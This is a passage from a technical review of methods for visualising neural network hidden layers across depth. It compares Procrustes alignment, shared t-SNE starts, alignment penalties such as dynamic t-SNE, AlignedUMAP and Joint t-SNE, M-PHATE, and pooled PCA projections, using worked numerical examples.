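The quarter turn moves every cluster by 2, which gives a mismatch of 4 × 4 = 16, and alignment removes all of it. Alignment also removes a swap of opposite corners, which is a reflection across a diagonal. Neither change alters the distances between clusters.

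A swap of adjacent corners does change some distances. If the clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, 1) change places, each moves by 2 and the mismatch is 8. The matrix product is

$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

so the singular values are 4 and 0, and the best possible mismatch is 8 + 8 − 2 × 4 = 8. Alignment gains nothing. Two choices of $R$ are equally good: leaving the map alone, or mirroring it from left to right. The mirror image puts the two swapped clusters back in their places but swaps the other two. A viewer of the aligned maps could therefore blame the wrong pair.

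If we also allow rescaling, the mismatch falls to 6, but only because the best fit shrinks the first map to half its size. The clusters are still in the wrong places. In *Sensitivity to parameter and data variations in dimensionality reduction techniques*, García-Fernández, Verleysen and colleagues left rescaling out of their alignment because it can make maps cluttered.

They tested alignment on artificial shapes such as a rolled-up sheet, feeding the same 1000 points to each projection method in different random orders. Isomap, locally linear embedding and Laplacian eigenmaps compute their maps from eigenvectors, as PCA does. Their maps differed between runs mainly by rotation and mirroring, which Procrustes alignment easily removed. Alignment worked better when the two maps already had similar shapes.

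t-SNE maps of different layers often lack that similarity because of the rearrangements described earlier, and Rauber and colleagues rejected alignment after the fact for this reason. They cite a comparison of many projection methods by García-Fernández, Verleysen and Lee (2013), in *Stability Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Techniques Attending to Data and Parameter Variations*.

Alignment can also make clusters that stayed still appear to move. Suppose the cluster at (1, 1) moves to (1, 5) and the other three stay where they are. The average of the map rises by 1, so alignment shifts the second map down by 1 and then turns it by about 18 degrees to get the best fit. On the aligned maps, the three clusters that stayed still appear to move by 0.7 to 1.4, and the cluster that moved by 4 appears to move by only 2.8. Minimising squared distances spreads one large movement over all the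 points, so a small movement after alignment may be a side effect of a large one elsewhere.

### Rotating the activations themselves

The Procrustes formula works in any number of dimensions, so if two layers have the same width, one could rotate the activation vectors of one layer towards those of the other before drawing any map. But a sample of inputs may not determine the whole rotation. If none of the sampled vectors vary along some direction, $X^\top Y$ has a singular value of zero. The corresponding columns of $U$ and $V$ are then arbitrary, as the left-right mirroring was in the square.

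Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, measured how large this arbitrary part can be. They compared separately trained digit classifiers rather than layers of one network, fitting a rotation between the classifiers' 512-neuron last hidden layers. They had trained the classifiers to neural collapse, a state in which the activation vectors for each digit shrink almost to a single point. In the three networks they examined, the activations spanned 105 to 138 of the 512 dimensions before the collapse and only 45 to 50 after it, counting a direction if its singular value exceeded one ten-thousandth of the largest.

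A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 independent angles. If the sample fixes what happens to 50 dimensions, the rotation of the other 462 is free, which leaves 106,491 angles, or 81%, undetermined.

Truong and Phan used the fitted rotation to apply one network's final classification step to another network's activations, and the resulting outputs were off by about 13%. When they randomly varied the part of the rotation that the sample did not determine and kept the rest fixed, the outputs stayed the same to four decimal places. The error therefore came from a real mismatch within the directions that the sample did determine. They ran this test only on collapsed networks trained on MNIST, where the activations barely extend beyond those directions.

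The undetermined part of the rotation is usually harmless in a map of the sampled inputs, because those inputs have almost no component in it. It matters when someone applies the rotation to new inputs. Suppose an analyst uses 200 sentences to fit a rotation between two layers of a language model whose residual stream is 4096 wide. After centring, the sentences span at most 199 dimensions. A new sentence's vector may well have a component in the other 3897, which the fit would rotate arbitrarily.

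### Where each run starts

Aligning the maps afterwards can't undo a rearrangement, so the analyst can try to prevent one by giving every layer's t-SNE run the same start. There is good evidence that the start has a large effect on where clusters end up. In a 2021 comment in *Nature Biotechnology*, Kobak and Linderman used three single-cell datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells each to compare t-SNE maps of random subsamples with a map of the full dataset, ignoring flips. The coordinates of the same cells had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.33 with random starts, but 0.92 to 0.98 when each run started from a PCA map.

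A subsample has nearly the same PCA map as the full collection, so the second group of runs all began from nearly the same arrangement and mostly kept it. Kobak and Linderman explain that t-SNE mainly pulls close neighbours together, and that the overall arrangement has little influence on how it moves points. In their example of 7000 points on a slightly noisy ring, t-SNE produces a knot from a random start but recovers the ring from a PCA start.

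But these were samples of the same data. The PCA maps of two different layers may differ, so they do not guarantee a common start.

The simplest alternative is to give every layer the same random start. García-Fernández and colleagues found that identical starting positions made t-SNE much steadier when the same 1000 points arrived in a different order. The benefit shrinks once the data changes. The ten tightening clusters described earlier kept changing places even though every run had the same random start. Rauber and colleagues used the same random start for every epoch when mapping the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on the SVHN house numbers, and successive maps still did not change smoothly, for instance between epochs 24 and 25. This is probably because a random start contains no arrangement to keep.

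### Starting each layer from the previous map

A finished map is a more informative start because it already has neighbours together and clusters apart. Rauber and colleagues tried starting each layer from the finished map of the layer before, but called this a poor alternative. Later maps have been optimised more than earlier ones, which is the same fault as in the sequence of identical copies described earlier.

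Starting from a finished map can also constrain the next map too much. In the 2016 paper, Rauber and colleagues point out that gradient descent may have trouble overcoming the initial arrangement, because a point that is far away on the map has little effect on another point's movement. In the t-SNE gradient given earlier, for a fixed difference between $p_{ij}$ and $q_{ij}$, the pull between two points at distance $d$ is proportional to $d/(1+d^2)$, which is 0.5 at a distance of 1 but only about 0.02 at a distance of 50. Suppose layer 3 moves an image of a 4 in among the 9s. If the two clusters are far apart on the starting map, the image's new neighbours pull on it only weakly, and it may stay with the 4s. The maps would then look stable even though the representation had changed.

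### One starting map for all four layers

As a compromise, Rauber and colleagues ran t-SNE on the first hidden layer from a random start, then used the resulting map as the starting point for every layer, including the first. Each layer's final map therefore comes from two runs, one shared and one specific to that layer, so the amount of optimisation no longer grows with depth.

They applied this to the trained MNIST classifier and its 2000 test images, using the default settings of a fast, approximate version of t-SNE. This produced four maps, one per hidden layer. To show all four in one picture, they drew a trail for each image through its four positions and bundled similar trails together, with colour showing the digit and brightness showing the layer depth.

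The clusters stayed in much the same places in all four maps, and the digits were already reasonably well separated at the first hidden layer. In later layers, some clusters became more compact and some moved away from the others. Only a few trails ran between clusters, which means that few images changed cluster between layers. Rauber and colleagues concluded that the layers after the first mainly refine existing clusters.

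The stable positions are weak evidence, because the shared start encourages them. The small number of stray trails is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the shared start might have kept an image in place on the map even when its neighbours changed. The increasing compactness is harder to attribute to the start. Both of layer 1's runs used its own data, while the other layers had only one such run, so any advantage in optimisation should have gone to layer 1. But a smaller cluster on a t-SNE map does not prove that the activation vectors lie closer together.

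Other results make the conclusion plausible for MNIST. A t-SNE map of the raw pixels has a neighbourhood hit of 89.12%, so the digits are easy to separate even before the network processes them. The clusters at layer 1 are therefore unsurprising.

In *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers*, Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad trained a network of the same design and drew its layers with a different method, which pulls the maps towards one another while it computes them. They also found little movement between layers. They then trained a smaller network with only the first hidden layer. After 100 epochs it classified 98.49% of the digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for the full network, a difference of eight images in 10,000. One hidden layer is clearly enough for this task, which fits the idea that the other three add little. But the smaller network was trained separately,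 so its accuracy cannot show what those three layers do in the original one.

### Harder images

Later layers improve class separation more on harder data. In the SVHN network of Rauber and colleagues, the neighbourhood hit rose from 52.78% at the first hidden layer to 67% at the last, which had scored 20.94% before training. Most of the networks they trained had clearly poorer separation in the first hidden layer than in the last. Comparing these scores requires no alignment, because the neighbourhood hit doesn't depend on where the clusters lie or how the map is oriented.

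So the finding that later layers mainly tighten existing clusters holds for MNIST but not for SVHN. At the first layer of the SVHN network, nearly half of a point's neighbours on the map belong to other digits, and many clusters still have to form. A starting map from that layer would provide much less useful structure, and t-SNE would have to move many more points to fit the later layers.

Cantareira and colleagues found even less regular changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of objects and animals. Their four-layer network classified only 28% of the images correctly after 100 epochs. The points moved along twisted paths between its layers, repeatedly approaching and leaving one another, rather than spreading out steadily as the researchers had expected them to in a well-trained network.

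A shared start also worked badly when Rauber and colleagues tried it across training epochs. They say the pictures were significantly harder to interpret than those of the layers because the representation changed greatly in the first epoch, points moved a lot within their clusters, and there were typically hundreds of maps to summarise. They switched to a single projection of all epochs together. Large changes probably cause problems across layers too, because a start taken from one end of a sequence is a poor guide to the other end if the two differ greatly.

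### What happens after the start

In *Exploring Neural Network Hidden Layer Activity Using Vector Fields*, Cantareira, Etemad and Paulovich (2020) object that Rauber and colleagues' shared start is "prone to problems in alignment". Their earlier paper makes the same criticism and also mentions problems with performance. Both papers give the criticism one sentence in their reviews of previous work and don't measure the misalignment, so it carries less weight than an experiment would.

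A shared start fixes only the initial position of each point. t-SNE then optimizes each layer's map separately, and its objective for layer 3 includes nothing about layer 2. If two arrangements of the clusters fit layer 3 equally well, they score the same even if only one resembles layer 2. The descent may stay near the starting arrangement because distant points pull weakly on each other, but that depends on the data, and the analyst has no setting to control how strong this effect is.

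Cantareira and colleagues also warn that fixing the same initial settings for several projections often means trading the accuracy of small neighbourhoods against that of large distances within each map, because the methods were not designed for comparison. In *A Generic Model for Projection Alignment Applied to Neural Network Visualization*, Cantareira and Paulovich (2020) attribute the poor results of many methods on different hidden layers to the lack of an alignment factor, a part of the computation that ensures visible differences reflect the activations. Rauber and colleagues had similarly ended the 2017 paper by suggesting that their own method would benefit from projection techniques designed for data that change over time.

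## How can alignment be built into the projection itself?

An **alignment penalty** acts throughout each layer's optimisation, whereas a shared start influences only the beginning. The penalty is an extra term in the projection's loss function that grows when the same input has different positions on different layers' maps. Its weight λ sets the trade-off between reducing these differences and keeping each layer's map accurate.

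### Dynamic t-SNE

Rauber and colleagues added such a penalty to t-SNE in the 2016 paper, partly because of the trouble they had had with drawing network activations. Let $y_i[t]$ be the position of input $i$ on the map of layer $t$, and $C[t]$ the ordinary t-SNE cost of that map. With $n$ inputs and $T$ layers, dynamic t-SNE minimises

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C[t] + \frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert y_i[t]-y_i[t+1]\rVert^2$$

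The first sum penalises each map for distorting its own layer's neighbourhoods. The second adds up the squared length of every step in every input's trail. Suppose one input's positions at three successive layers lie on a line, at 0, 1 and 4. Its steps have lengths 1 and 3, so its squared movement is 1 + 9 = 10. Moving the middle position to 2 would give two steps of length 2 and a total of 8, the lowest possible with those end points.

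Gradient descent finds this out from the slope of the cost. For a layer with a neighbour on each side,

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i[t]} = \frac{\partial C[t]}{\partial y_i[t]} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\big(2y_i[t]-y_i[t-1]-y_i[t+1]\big)$$

The first part is the usual t-SNE gradient. In the example, the bracket is 2 − 0 − 4 = −2. Descent moves against the gradient, so the penalty pushes the middle position right, towards the midpoint at 2. The first and last layers have only one neighbour each, so the penalty pulls the positions at 0 and 4 towards 1.

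At λ = 0, dynamic t-SNE reduces to separate t-SNE runs from the same random start. A very large λ forces all the layers to share one map. The layers then affect that map only through the average of their probabilities $p_{ij}$, so the result is a t-SNE map of the averaged neighbourhoods, repeated for all $T$ layers.

The effect of intermediate values of λ depends on the size of the map. The $p_{ij}$ sum to 1, so those for an average point sum to $1/n$, and the factor $d/(1+d^2)$ in the t-SNE gradient never exceeds one half. All of a point's neighbours together can therefore attract it with a force of at most about $4 \times \tfrac{1}{n} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2/n$. The penalty pulls a point at distance $m$ from the midpoint of its two adjacent positions with a force of $2\lambda m/n$, which has no upper limit and equals the t-SNE maximum when $m = 1/\lambda$. With λ = 0.1, the penalty outweighs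 the attraction of a point's true neighbours beyond 10 map units, and t-SNE maps of a few thousand points are usually several tens of units wide. With λ = 0.01, that distance is 100 units. These figures are rough, because other points also repel the point and the adjacent positions move too.

With λ = 0.1, Rauber and colleagues obtained the steady maps of the ten tightening clusters mentioned earlier. The clusters became more compact only in the later steps, and stray points became easier to follow. For the last hidden layer of the SVHN network, the maps changed smoothly over 100 epochs, including between epochs 24 and 25, where maps from separate runs had not. The method took about as long as separate t-SNE runs. Rauber and colleagues judged these results by eye and called them preliminary. Both experiments compared time steps or epochs rather than layers.

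The penalty for a given movement on the map is the same however far the activation vectors moved. Rauber and colleagues considered allowing more movement on the map where the vectors move more, but rejected the idea because a layer can shift every vector a long way while keeping most of the distances between them. The map would then be allowed to change a lot, although t-SNE depends only on those distances.

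### Why layers can have different widths

The cost above uses each layer's activation vectors only to compute distances between inputs at that layer, which t-SNE turns into probabilities. The penalty compares positions on the plane, which have two coordinates whatever the layer. Dynamic t-SNE can therefore align layers with 3136, 512 and 10 neurons as easily as three layers of 1000. The numbering of the neurons and the scale of the activations don't matter either. Besides the activations, the method needs only the correspondence.

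### Pulling every layer towards the average position

Cantareira and colleagues apply the same principle to UMAP, using a model that Cantareira and Paulovich designed for any projection that works by gradient descent. For layer $k$, the cost is

$$C[k] = (1-\lambda)\,C_{\text{umap}}[k] + \lambda\gamma\,C_{\text{alignment}}[k], \qquad C_{\text{alignment}}[k] = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(y_i[k],\, \bar y_i\big)$$

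where $\bar y_i$ is the current average of input $i$'s positions over all layers and $d$ is the distance to it. The program resets the scaling factor $\gamma$ at every iteration, presumably to keep the two parts comparable in size. Cantareira and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in all their experiments.

For the input at 0, 1 and 4, the penalty pulls all three positions towards their average, 5/3. Reordering the positions to 1, 0 and 4 leaves the average unchanged but raises dynamic t-SNE's squared movement from 10 to 1 + 16 = 17. For a slow drift through 0, 1 and 2, dynamic t-SNE pulls each end inwards by one step and leaves the middle position where it is, because it is already midway between its neighbours. The pull on the ends stays the same however many layers the drift lasts, whereas a pull towards the average opposes the drift along its whole length.

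Cantareira and colleagues divide each layer's activations by the average length of its vectors before projecting them, because layers with very different numbers of neurons produce distances of very different sizes. UMAP already adapts to the distances around each point, so this step probably matters more when another projection replaces it.

They chose UMAP as a compromise because they distrusted the distances between t-SNE clusters and found that another candidate, Visual Feature Fusion, did poorly on local neighbourhoods. Visual Feature Fusion averages the distance between each pair of inputs over all layers, draws one guide map from the averages, and then pulls every point in each layer's map towards its counterpart in the guide.

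### Aligned-UMAP

The most accessible implementation is the AlignedUMAP class in the umap-learn software. Its tutorial, *How to use AlignedUMAP*, lists two alternatives discussed in the previous section: Procrustes alignment of finished maps and starting one map from another. It recommends optimising the maps together because this generally aligns them better.

The user supplies a list of datasets and, for each consecutive pair, a dictionary that matches the rows of one to the rows of the next. For 2000 images followed through a network, every dictionary matches row 0 to row 0, row 1 to row 1, and so on. A dictionary can also leave some rows unmatched. umap-learn's *AlignedUMAP for Time Varying Data* maps the voting records of members of the US House of Representatives from 1990 onwards. Members join and leave over that time, and each period has its own list of votes.

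Two settings control the alignment. The regularisation is the weight λ, and the window size is the number of datasets in each direction that the program aligns a map with. The program chains the dictionaries together to reach the more distant datasets. With a window of 2, for instance, it aligns layer 5 with layers 3, 4, 6 and 7. This approach lies between dynamic t-SNE, which links only adjacent layers, and the model of Cantareira and colleagues, which links all of them.

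The default alignment weight is 0.01. The voting example uses 0.1 and a window of 5 because the records are volatile. According to the tutorial, a larger weight keeps points aligned but lowers the embedding quality at each slice. Users can also add a new dataset to a finished sequence, but the new map can then be aligned only with earlier maps, and the results are less good, according to umap-learn.

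### Does the penalty manufacture continuity?

An alignment penalty can remove false movement, but it can also make a sudden change look gradual and show it at layers where it has not yet happened. This is because the penalty squares the distance an input moves between layers, so the total is smallest when the movement from one position to another is split into equal steps. If an input really jumps 4 units between two layers, the jump adds 16 to the penalty, while four steps of 1 unit add only 4.

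A small model shows how this can affect a comparison of layers. In it, separate maps would place two classes 0, 0 and 12 units apart at three layers, so only the third layer separates them. The model treats each layer's own loss as a spring that pulls the gap towards its true value, and the penalty as a spring of the same strength.

| | Gap at layer 1 | Gap at layer 2 | Gap at layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
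| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Penalty on steps between adjacent layers | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Pull towards the average over all layers | 2 | 2 | 8 |

With the first kind of penalty, the separation appears to begin at layer 1 and grow steadily. The pull towards the average keeps the jump in the correct place, between layers 2 and 3, but adds a false gap at layers 1 and 2. Real projections are not springs, and the size of the error depends on λ and on how strongly each layer's neighbourhoods resist the penalty.

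Rauber and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their own method, writing that clear separation between clusters in later maps can induce better separation in earlier ones. They justify it on the grounds that when two maps fit a step about equally well, the method's objective is lower for the one closer to the next step's map. This is reasonable for ten equidistant clusters, where the data give no reason to prefer one arrangement to another, but less reassuring when the aim is to find where in a network two classes separate. Changing the distance between points that are not neighbours has little effect on the t-SNE objective, so a map can exaggerate the gap between two barely separate classes and still fit almost as well.

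*Joint t-SNE for Comparable Projections of Multiple High-Dimensional Datasets* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests dynamic t-SNE for these faults. It calls the false gradual movement a smoothing effect and refers to the influence of distant steps as long-range interference.

One of their tests uses handwritten digits whose changes are known exactly. The first dataset has 100 images each of the digits 0 to 4. In the second, they replaced the 0s with 9s and the 1s with a new set of 3s. The two groups of 3s should now mix, but dynamic t-SNE kept them apart, near their old positions. It also placed the 0s close to the 4s on the first map. Handwritten 9s resemble 4s, but the first dataset contains no 9s, so the 0s were close to the 4s because of the 9s that replaced them in the second dataset.

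In another test, they moved two of five artificial clusters onto the same centre. Dynamic t-SNE showed the two clusters overlapping only partially. They tried weights (λ) of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and as λ increased, the projection placed the clusters too close together before the move and too far apart after it, by growing amounts.

Their third test used actual network layers, which is rare in this literature. They passed 700 photographs from ten classes through the image classifier VGG-16 and mapped its last four layers before the output probabilities. Two classes of birds lay far apart at the last convolutional layer. At the second fully connected layer after that, the other methods placed them close together, but dynamic t-SNE kept them largely separated because its penalty carried the earlier arrangement forwards.

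Nobody knows the correct map for VGG-16, but the t-SNE cost of each map shows how well it fits its own layer. Lower is better, and every method in this comparison used a weight of 0.1 where it had one:

| Data | t-SNE, same random start | Dynamic t-SNE | Joint t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clusters that only tighten | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Five clusters that move, split and merge | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
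| Digits with two classes replaced | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Layers of VGG-16 | 0.60 | 1.01 | 0.65 |

Compared with the original t-SNE, dynamic t-SNE raises the loss by about 4% on the tightening clusters that Rauber and colleagues created to test it, by 16% where whole classes change, and by 68% on the layers of VGG-16. Its maps of VGG-16 also preserve a smaller share of nearest neighbours, 0.48 instead of 0.56. A penalty that does little harm when the data change gradually can be too rigid for layers. Part of the difference may come from the software, since Wang and colleagues used a separate program for dynamic t-SNE. Running that program at λ = 0 would have isolated the penalty's effect.

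### Joint t-SNE: aligning only what stays the same

In their own method, Wang and colleagues try to avoid the fault by weakening the penalty wherever the data change. They link each input to its $k$ nearest neighbours at each layer, with $k$ = 3 in their experiments, and then score how well each input's surroundings are preserved between two adjacent layers. The score is the share of neighbours that the input keeps, multiplied by the similarity of the patterns of links around it, which is measured by counting small connected shapes of three to five points. If an input keeps two of its three neighbours and the patterns have a similarity of 0.9, its score is 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. An input whose neighbours are all new scores 0, even if the links around it form the same pattern as before.

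For a link between inputs $i$ and $j$ that exists at both layers, the weight $s_{ij}$ is the product of the two inputs' scores. Two inputs that each score 0.6 give a weight of 0.36. The first layer gets an ordinary t-SNE map, and the cost of each later map is

$$C[t+1] = C_{\text{t-SNE}}[t+1] + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{i\neq j} s_{ij}\,\big\lVert (y_i[t]-y_j[t]) - (y_i[t+1]-y_j[t+1])\big\rVert^2$$

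where $M$ is the number of shared links. (Wang and colleagues write the weight as γ.) The penalty concerns the arrow from one input to the other. If two inputs move together, the arrow between them stays the same and they pay nothing. If the arrow turns or stretches, they pay in proportion to how similar their surroundings remained.

Comparing neighbour links works for layers of any width. It also gets around the difficulty that made Rauber and colleagues treat all movement alike. When the activations rotate rigidly, each point keeps the same nearest neighbours, so Joint t-SNE detects no change and keeps the map still.

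In the digit test, the two groups of 3s overlapped fully on the second map, while the 2s, which Wang and colleagues had not changed, kept their arrangement. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 made little difference to the merging clusters in the artificial data. Wang and colleagues also report that their maps are far more consistent than dynamic t-SNE's. However, they measure consistency by how much the arrows inside unchanged clusters differ between two maps, which is very close to what the Joint t-SNE penalty minimises, so a good score is unsurprising. The figures on fit to each layer are better evidence.

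The penalty does not constrain the position of a cluster that has no shared links to the rest of the map, because shifting the whole cluster leaves every arrow unchanged. With only three neighbours per input, well-separated classes may easily have no links between them. Their positions then depend on the t-SNE cost and on where the optimisation starts, as they do without the penalty.

Joint t-SNE also projects the layers in order, using each map as the reference for the next. Separation that emerges only in later layers therefore cannot affect earlier maps, but an arbitrary arrangement in the first map can persist through the whole sequence. Joint t-SNE saves memory by handling only two layers at a time. Dynamic t-SNE, which loads all the layers at once, failed on the full set of VGG-16 layers.

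### M-PHATE: one graph for all steps

The methods so far draw a separate map for each layer and tie the maps together. In *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) put every step into one graph and draw it once. They built their method, M-PHATE, for training epochs, and its points are neurons, not inputs. They describe each neuron by its activations on a fixed sample of inputs. They standardise these activations to mean 0 and variance 1 for each neuron, since the next layer can undo any difference in size by changing its weights.

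With $z_i[t]$ for the description of neuron $i$ at epoch $t$, the strength of the link between two points of the graph is

$$K\big((t,i),(u,j)\big) = \begin{cases} \exp\big(-\lVert z_i[t]-z_j[t]\rVert^{\alpha}/\sigma_{t,i}^{\alpha}\big) & \text{if } t=u \\ \exp\big(-\lVert z_i[t]-z_i[u]\rVert^{2}/\epsilon^{2}\big) & \text{if } i=j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line links different neurons within one epoch, with a width $\sigma_{t,i}$ that adapts to the local density of points and an exponent $\alpha$ that sets how fast the link fades. The second links a neuron to itself at other epochs. Different neurons at different epochs are not directly linked. In the main example, a digit classifier with three layers of 64 neurons over 300 epochs, the graph has 57,600 points, and fewer than 1% of the possible pairs are linked.

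An existing projection method called PHATE then turns the graph into a map. For each point, it calculates where a walker who starts there and moves between points at random, favouring strong links, is likely to be after a certain number of steps. Two points end up close together on the map if walkers from both tend to reach the same places.

The links across epochs weaken when a neuron changes. A link has a strength of 0.37 when the two descriptions are $\epsilon$ apart, and about 0.0001 when they are $3\epsilon$ apart. A neuron that changes abruptly therefore loses most of its connection to its own past, whereas dynamic t-SNE would pull harder the farther a point moved. The maps show continuity over time better than structure within an epoch. M-PHATE preserved 95% of a neuron's ten nearest epochs but only 26% of its ten nearest neurons at the same epoch, though 26% was the best result among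 the methods that Gigante and colleagues compared. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) adapts the graph to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time.

M-PHATE can place neurons from different layers on the same map, because each neuron's description has one entry per sample input, whatever the width of its layer. Following inputs from layer to layer is harder. If inputs replaced neurons and layers replaced epochs, the links within each layer would pose no problem, but the second line of the formula would subtract an input's activation vector at one layer from its vector at another. That subtraction is impossible when the widths differ, and it means little in an ordinary classifier even when they match. Giving the links between layers a fixed strength would avoid the subtraction, but it would also remove the weakening that makes M-PHATE tolerant of abrupt change.

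### Guiding t-SNE from outside

A method can tie all the maps to a common guide instead of to one another. *Guided Stable Dynamic Projections*, by Vernier and colleagues, proposes two such methods for data that change over time.

Landmark dynamic t-SNE, or LD-tSNE, first draws a random sample of data points from all time steps, usually as many as there are in one step. These are the landmarks. PCA or t-SNE gives each landmark a fixed position on the plane. Every later map then minimises

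$$C = (1-\lambda)\,C_{\text{t-SNE}} + \lambda \sum_i\sum_{l} p_{i|l}\log\frac{p_{i|l}}{q_{il}}$$

where $l$ runs over the landmarks. The second term has the same form as the t-SNE cost, but compares each point only with the landmarks. A point that resembles a certain landmark in the data moves towards that landmark on the map. The influence goes one way, and the landmarks' own neighbourhood widths depend only on other landmarks, so the guide stays the same at every step. An analyst can also place landmarks by hand, for instance to reserve one corner of the map for failed runs of some process.

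Principal component dynamic t-SNE (PCD-tSNE) pulls each point towards its position in a single PCA of all time steps together. The PCA gives a two-column matrix $W$, which places the data point $x_i$ at $x_iW$. The t-SNE forces on each point have a weight of $1-\lambda$, and the pull towards its PCA position has a weight of $\lambda$. The result is the PCA map when $\lambda = 1$, and t-SNE with each map starting from the previous one when $\lambda = 0$.

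Neither guide penalises movement itself, so a point whose data vector jumps can also jump on the map as its PCA position or most similar landmarks change. This avoids the smoothing described above. It also means that a rigid rotation of the data moves the points, which dynamic t-SNE would prevent.

The guides are hard to use across layers because they require the layers to share coordinates. A landmark is a point in the data space, so it can be compared only with activation vectors that have the same coordinates, and the matrix $W$ has one row per coordinate. In a network whose last three layers have 3136, 512 and 10 neurons, neither the landmarks nor $W$ can be shared across those layers. In the MNIST classifier with four layers of 1000 neurons, the calculations are possible but meaningless, because the neurons of different layers do not correspond. The residual stream of a transformer formally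 meets the requirement, although its directions can change meaning with depth. Vernier and colleagues tested their methods on ten datasets, including one layer of an image classifier over 30 epochs, but no sequence of layers.

### Choosing λ

The same alignment weight has different effects in different methods. Dynamic t-SNE divides its penalty by the number of points, and a weight of 0.1 is already strong. PCD-tSNE does not divide its pull toward the PCA position, and Vernier and colleagues tried weights (λ) from 0.01 down to 0.0000001. The best balance often lay between these extremes, at a value that depended on the dataset. For 2000 points, the attraction between neighbours in t-SNE is at most about 2/2000 = 0.001 per point, so a pull with λ = 0.001 already matches it at one map unit from the PCA position.

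Rauber and colleagues say that the choice of λ depends on context and advise comparing λ = 0 with an arbitrary low value first. Cluster positions are unreliable even at λ = 0, so a difference in positions alone is not evidence against the penalty. Class separation and neighbourhoods are more useful to compare. If two classes overlap at layer 1 when λ = 0 but separate there when λ = 0.1, the later layers probably caused the gap. Recording the t-SNE cost of each layer also helps. If it hardly rises with λ, the penalty has mostly selected among maps that fit the data about equally well. If it rises sharply at one layer, the penalty is distorting that layer's map, probably because the representations change abruptly there.

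For the SVHN epochs, Rauber and colleagues saw no misleading bias at λ = 0.1 and suggested raising it further to gather more evidence. Wang and colleagues could not go above 0.1 in their tests because the optimisation became unstable and collapsed. Their steps may have been too long. If they kept the initial learning rate of 2400 from the 2016 paper, then with 500 points and λ = 0.1 the penalty would move a point 96% of the way to its midpoint in a single step. Doubling λ would carry the point past the midpoint to almost the same distance on the other side. Smaller steps should allow a larger λ, but the optimisation would take longer.

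*2-MAP* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds an alignment term to UMAP for comparing related datasets, such as the representations that two networks give to the same images. It automatically searches for a weight that encourages alignment while changing the fidelity of each map only minimally. This guards against the large loss of fit that dynamic t-SNE showed on VGG-16. It offers less protection against false gaps between classes, because such gaps may barely reduce the fit.

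Cantareira and colleagues warn that forced alignment can distort the maps, especially when the layers have conflicting distances or form different structures, and that viewers should not mistake the effects of alignment for patterns in the data. The maps hide real movement if the alignment weight λ is too high and show irrelevant movement if it is too low. Cantareira and colleagues fix λ at 0.1 and do not report how their maps of hidden layers change with other values.

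## Can one fixed projection serve every layer?

An alignment penalty leaves the analyst with a weight to choose and a risk of false continuity. Drawing every layer with exactly the same map avoids both. If the map is linear, the position of input $i$ at layer $t$ is

$$y_i[t] = (x_i[t] - \mu)\,W$$

where the vector $\mu$ and the two-column matrix $W$ are the same for all layers. Between two layers, the input moves by $(x_i[t+1]-x_i[t])W$ on the map. A point therefore stays still if its activation vector does. Since the columns of $W$ are perpendicular and have length 1, a point also never moves farther on the map than in the activation space. Random starts, flipped axes and unfinished optimisation can't cause any movement. The map can still hide movement, because any change perpendicular to its two axes disappears.

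Like the guided methods described earlier, a shared $W$ needs layers of equal width with matching coordinates, so it suits the residual stream but not ordinary classifiers. It also suits a network that applies the same update repeatedly. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) fits one PCA, with one common mean, to the 513 successive states of such a network as it works on a single maze. The map's two axes capture 77.0% of the variance, so it omits 23% even in this favourable case. The paper colours the map's background by decoding artificial states whose other coordinates are all set to their mean, and shows the predictions from the real states in a separate panel. A real state's prediction can differ from the background colour at its position because the state also varies in the directions the map omits.

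There are two common ways to obtain $W$. A **pooled projection** fits one PCA to the activation vectors of all layers, while a **reference-layer projection** fits PCA to one layer and applies the result to the rest. Running t-SNE or UMAP on the pooled activations also gives a single picture, but without the guarantee above, because neither method is linear.

Vernier and colleagues call pooling the global strategy. They write that it maximises stability by construction but usually lowers spatial quality, because one map must place the points from all time steps, including points that never occur together. Their data had the same measurements at every time step. Comparing layers raises further problems, because a layer can shift or stretch all its vectors at once.

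### Two layers ten units apart

Suppose two layers each give a cloud of points with variance 1 in every direction, and the means of the two clouds lie 10 apart. With equal numbers of points, the pooled mean lies halfway, 5 from each. Along the line through both means, the pooled variance is

$$1 + 5^2 = 26$$

of which 1 comes from the spread within the layers and 25 from the shift between them. In every other direction it is 1. PCA therefore takes the line through the means as its first axis, and the layers appear as two separate groups around −5 and +5. About 96% of the variance on this axis reflects only which layer a point came from.

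The second axis is no more informative, since all the remaining directions have equal variance and chance differences in the sample determine which one is chosen. The share of variance doesn't reveal the problem either. In a 1000-dimensional space the total variance is 1025, so the first axis accounts for only 2.5% of it.

More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the points has a mean at distance $d$ from the mean of the rest, the separation contributes a variance of $p(1-p)d^2$. Small steps between layers also add up. If the means of $L$ layers lie along a line, each a distance $s$ from the next, they contribute $s^2(L^2-1)/12$. With a step of 1, neighbouring layers overlap heavily, but 12 layers contribute 11.9 and 32 layers about 85. The first axis of a pooled PCA of a deep network is therefore likely to reflect depth.

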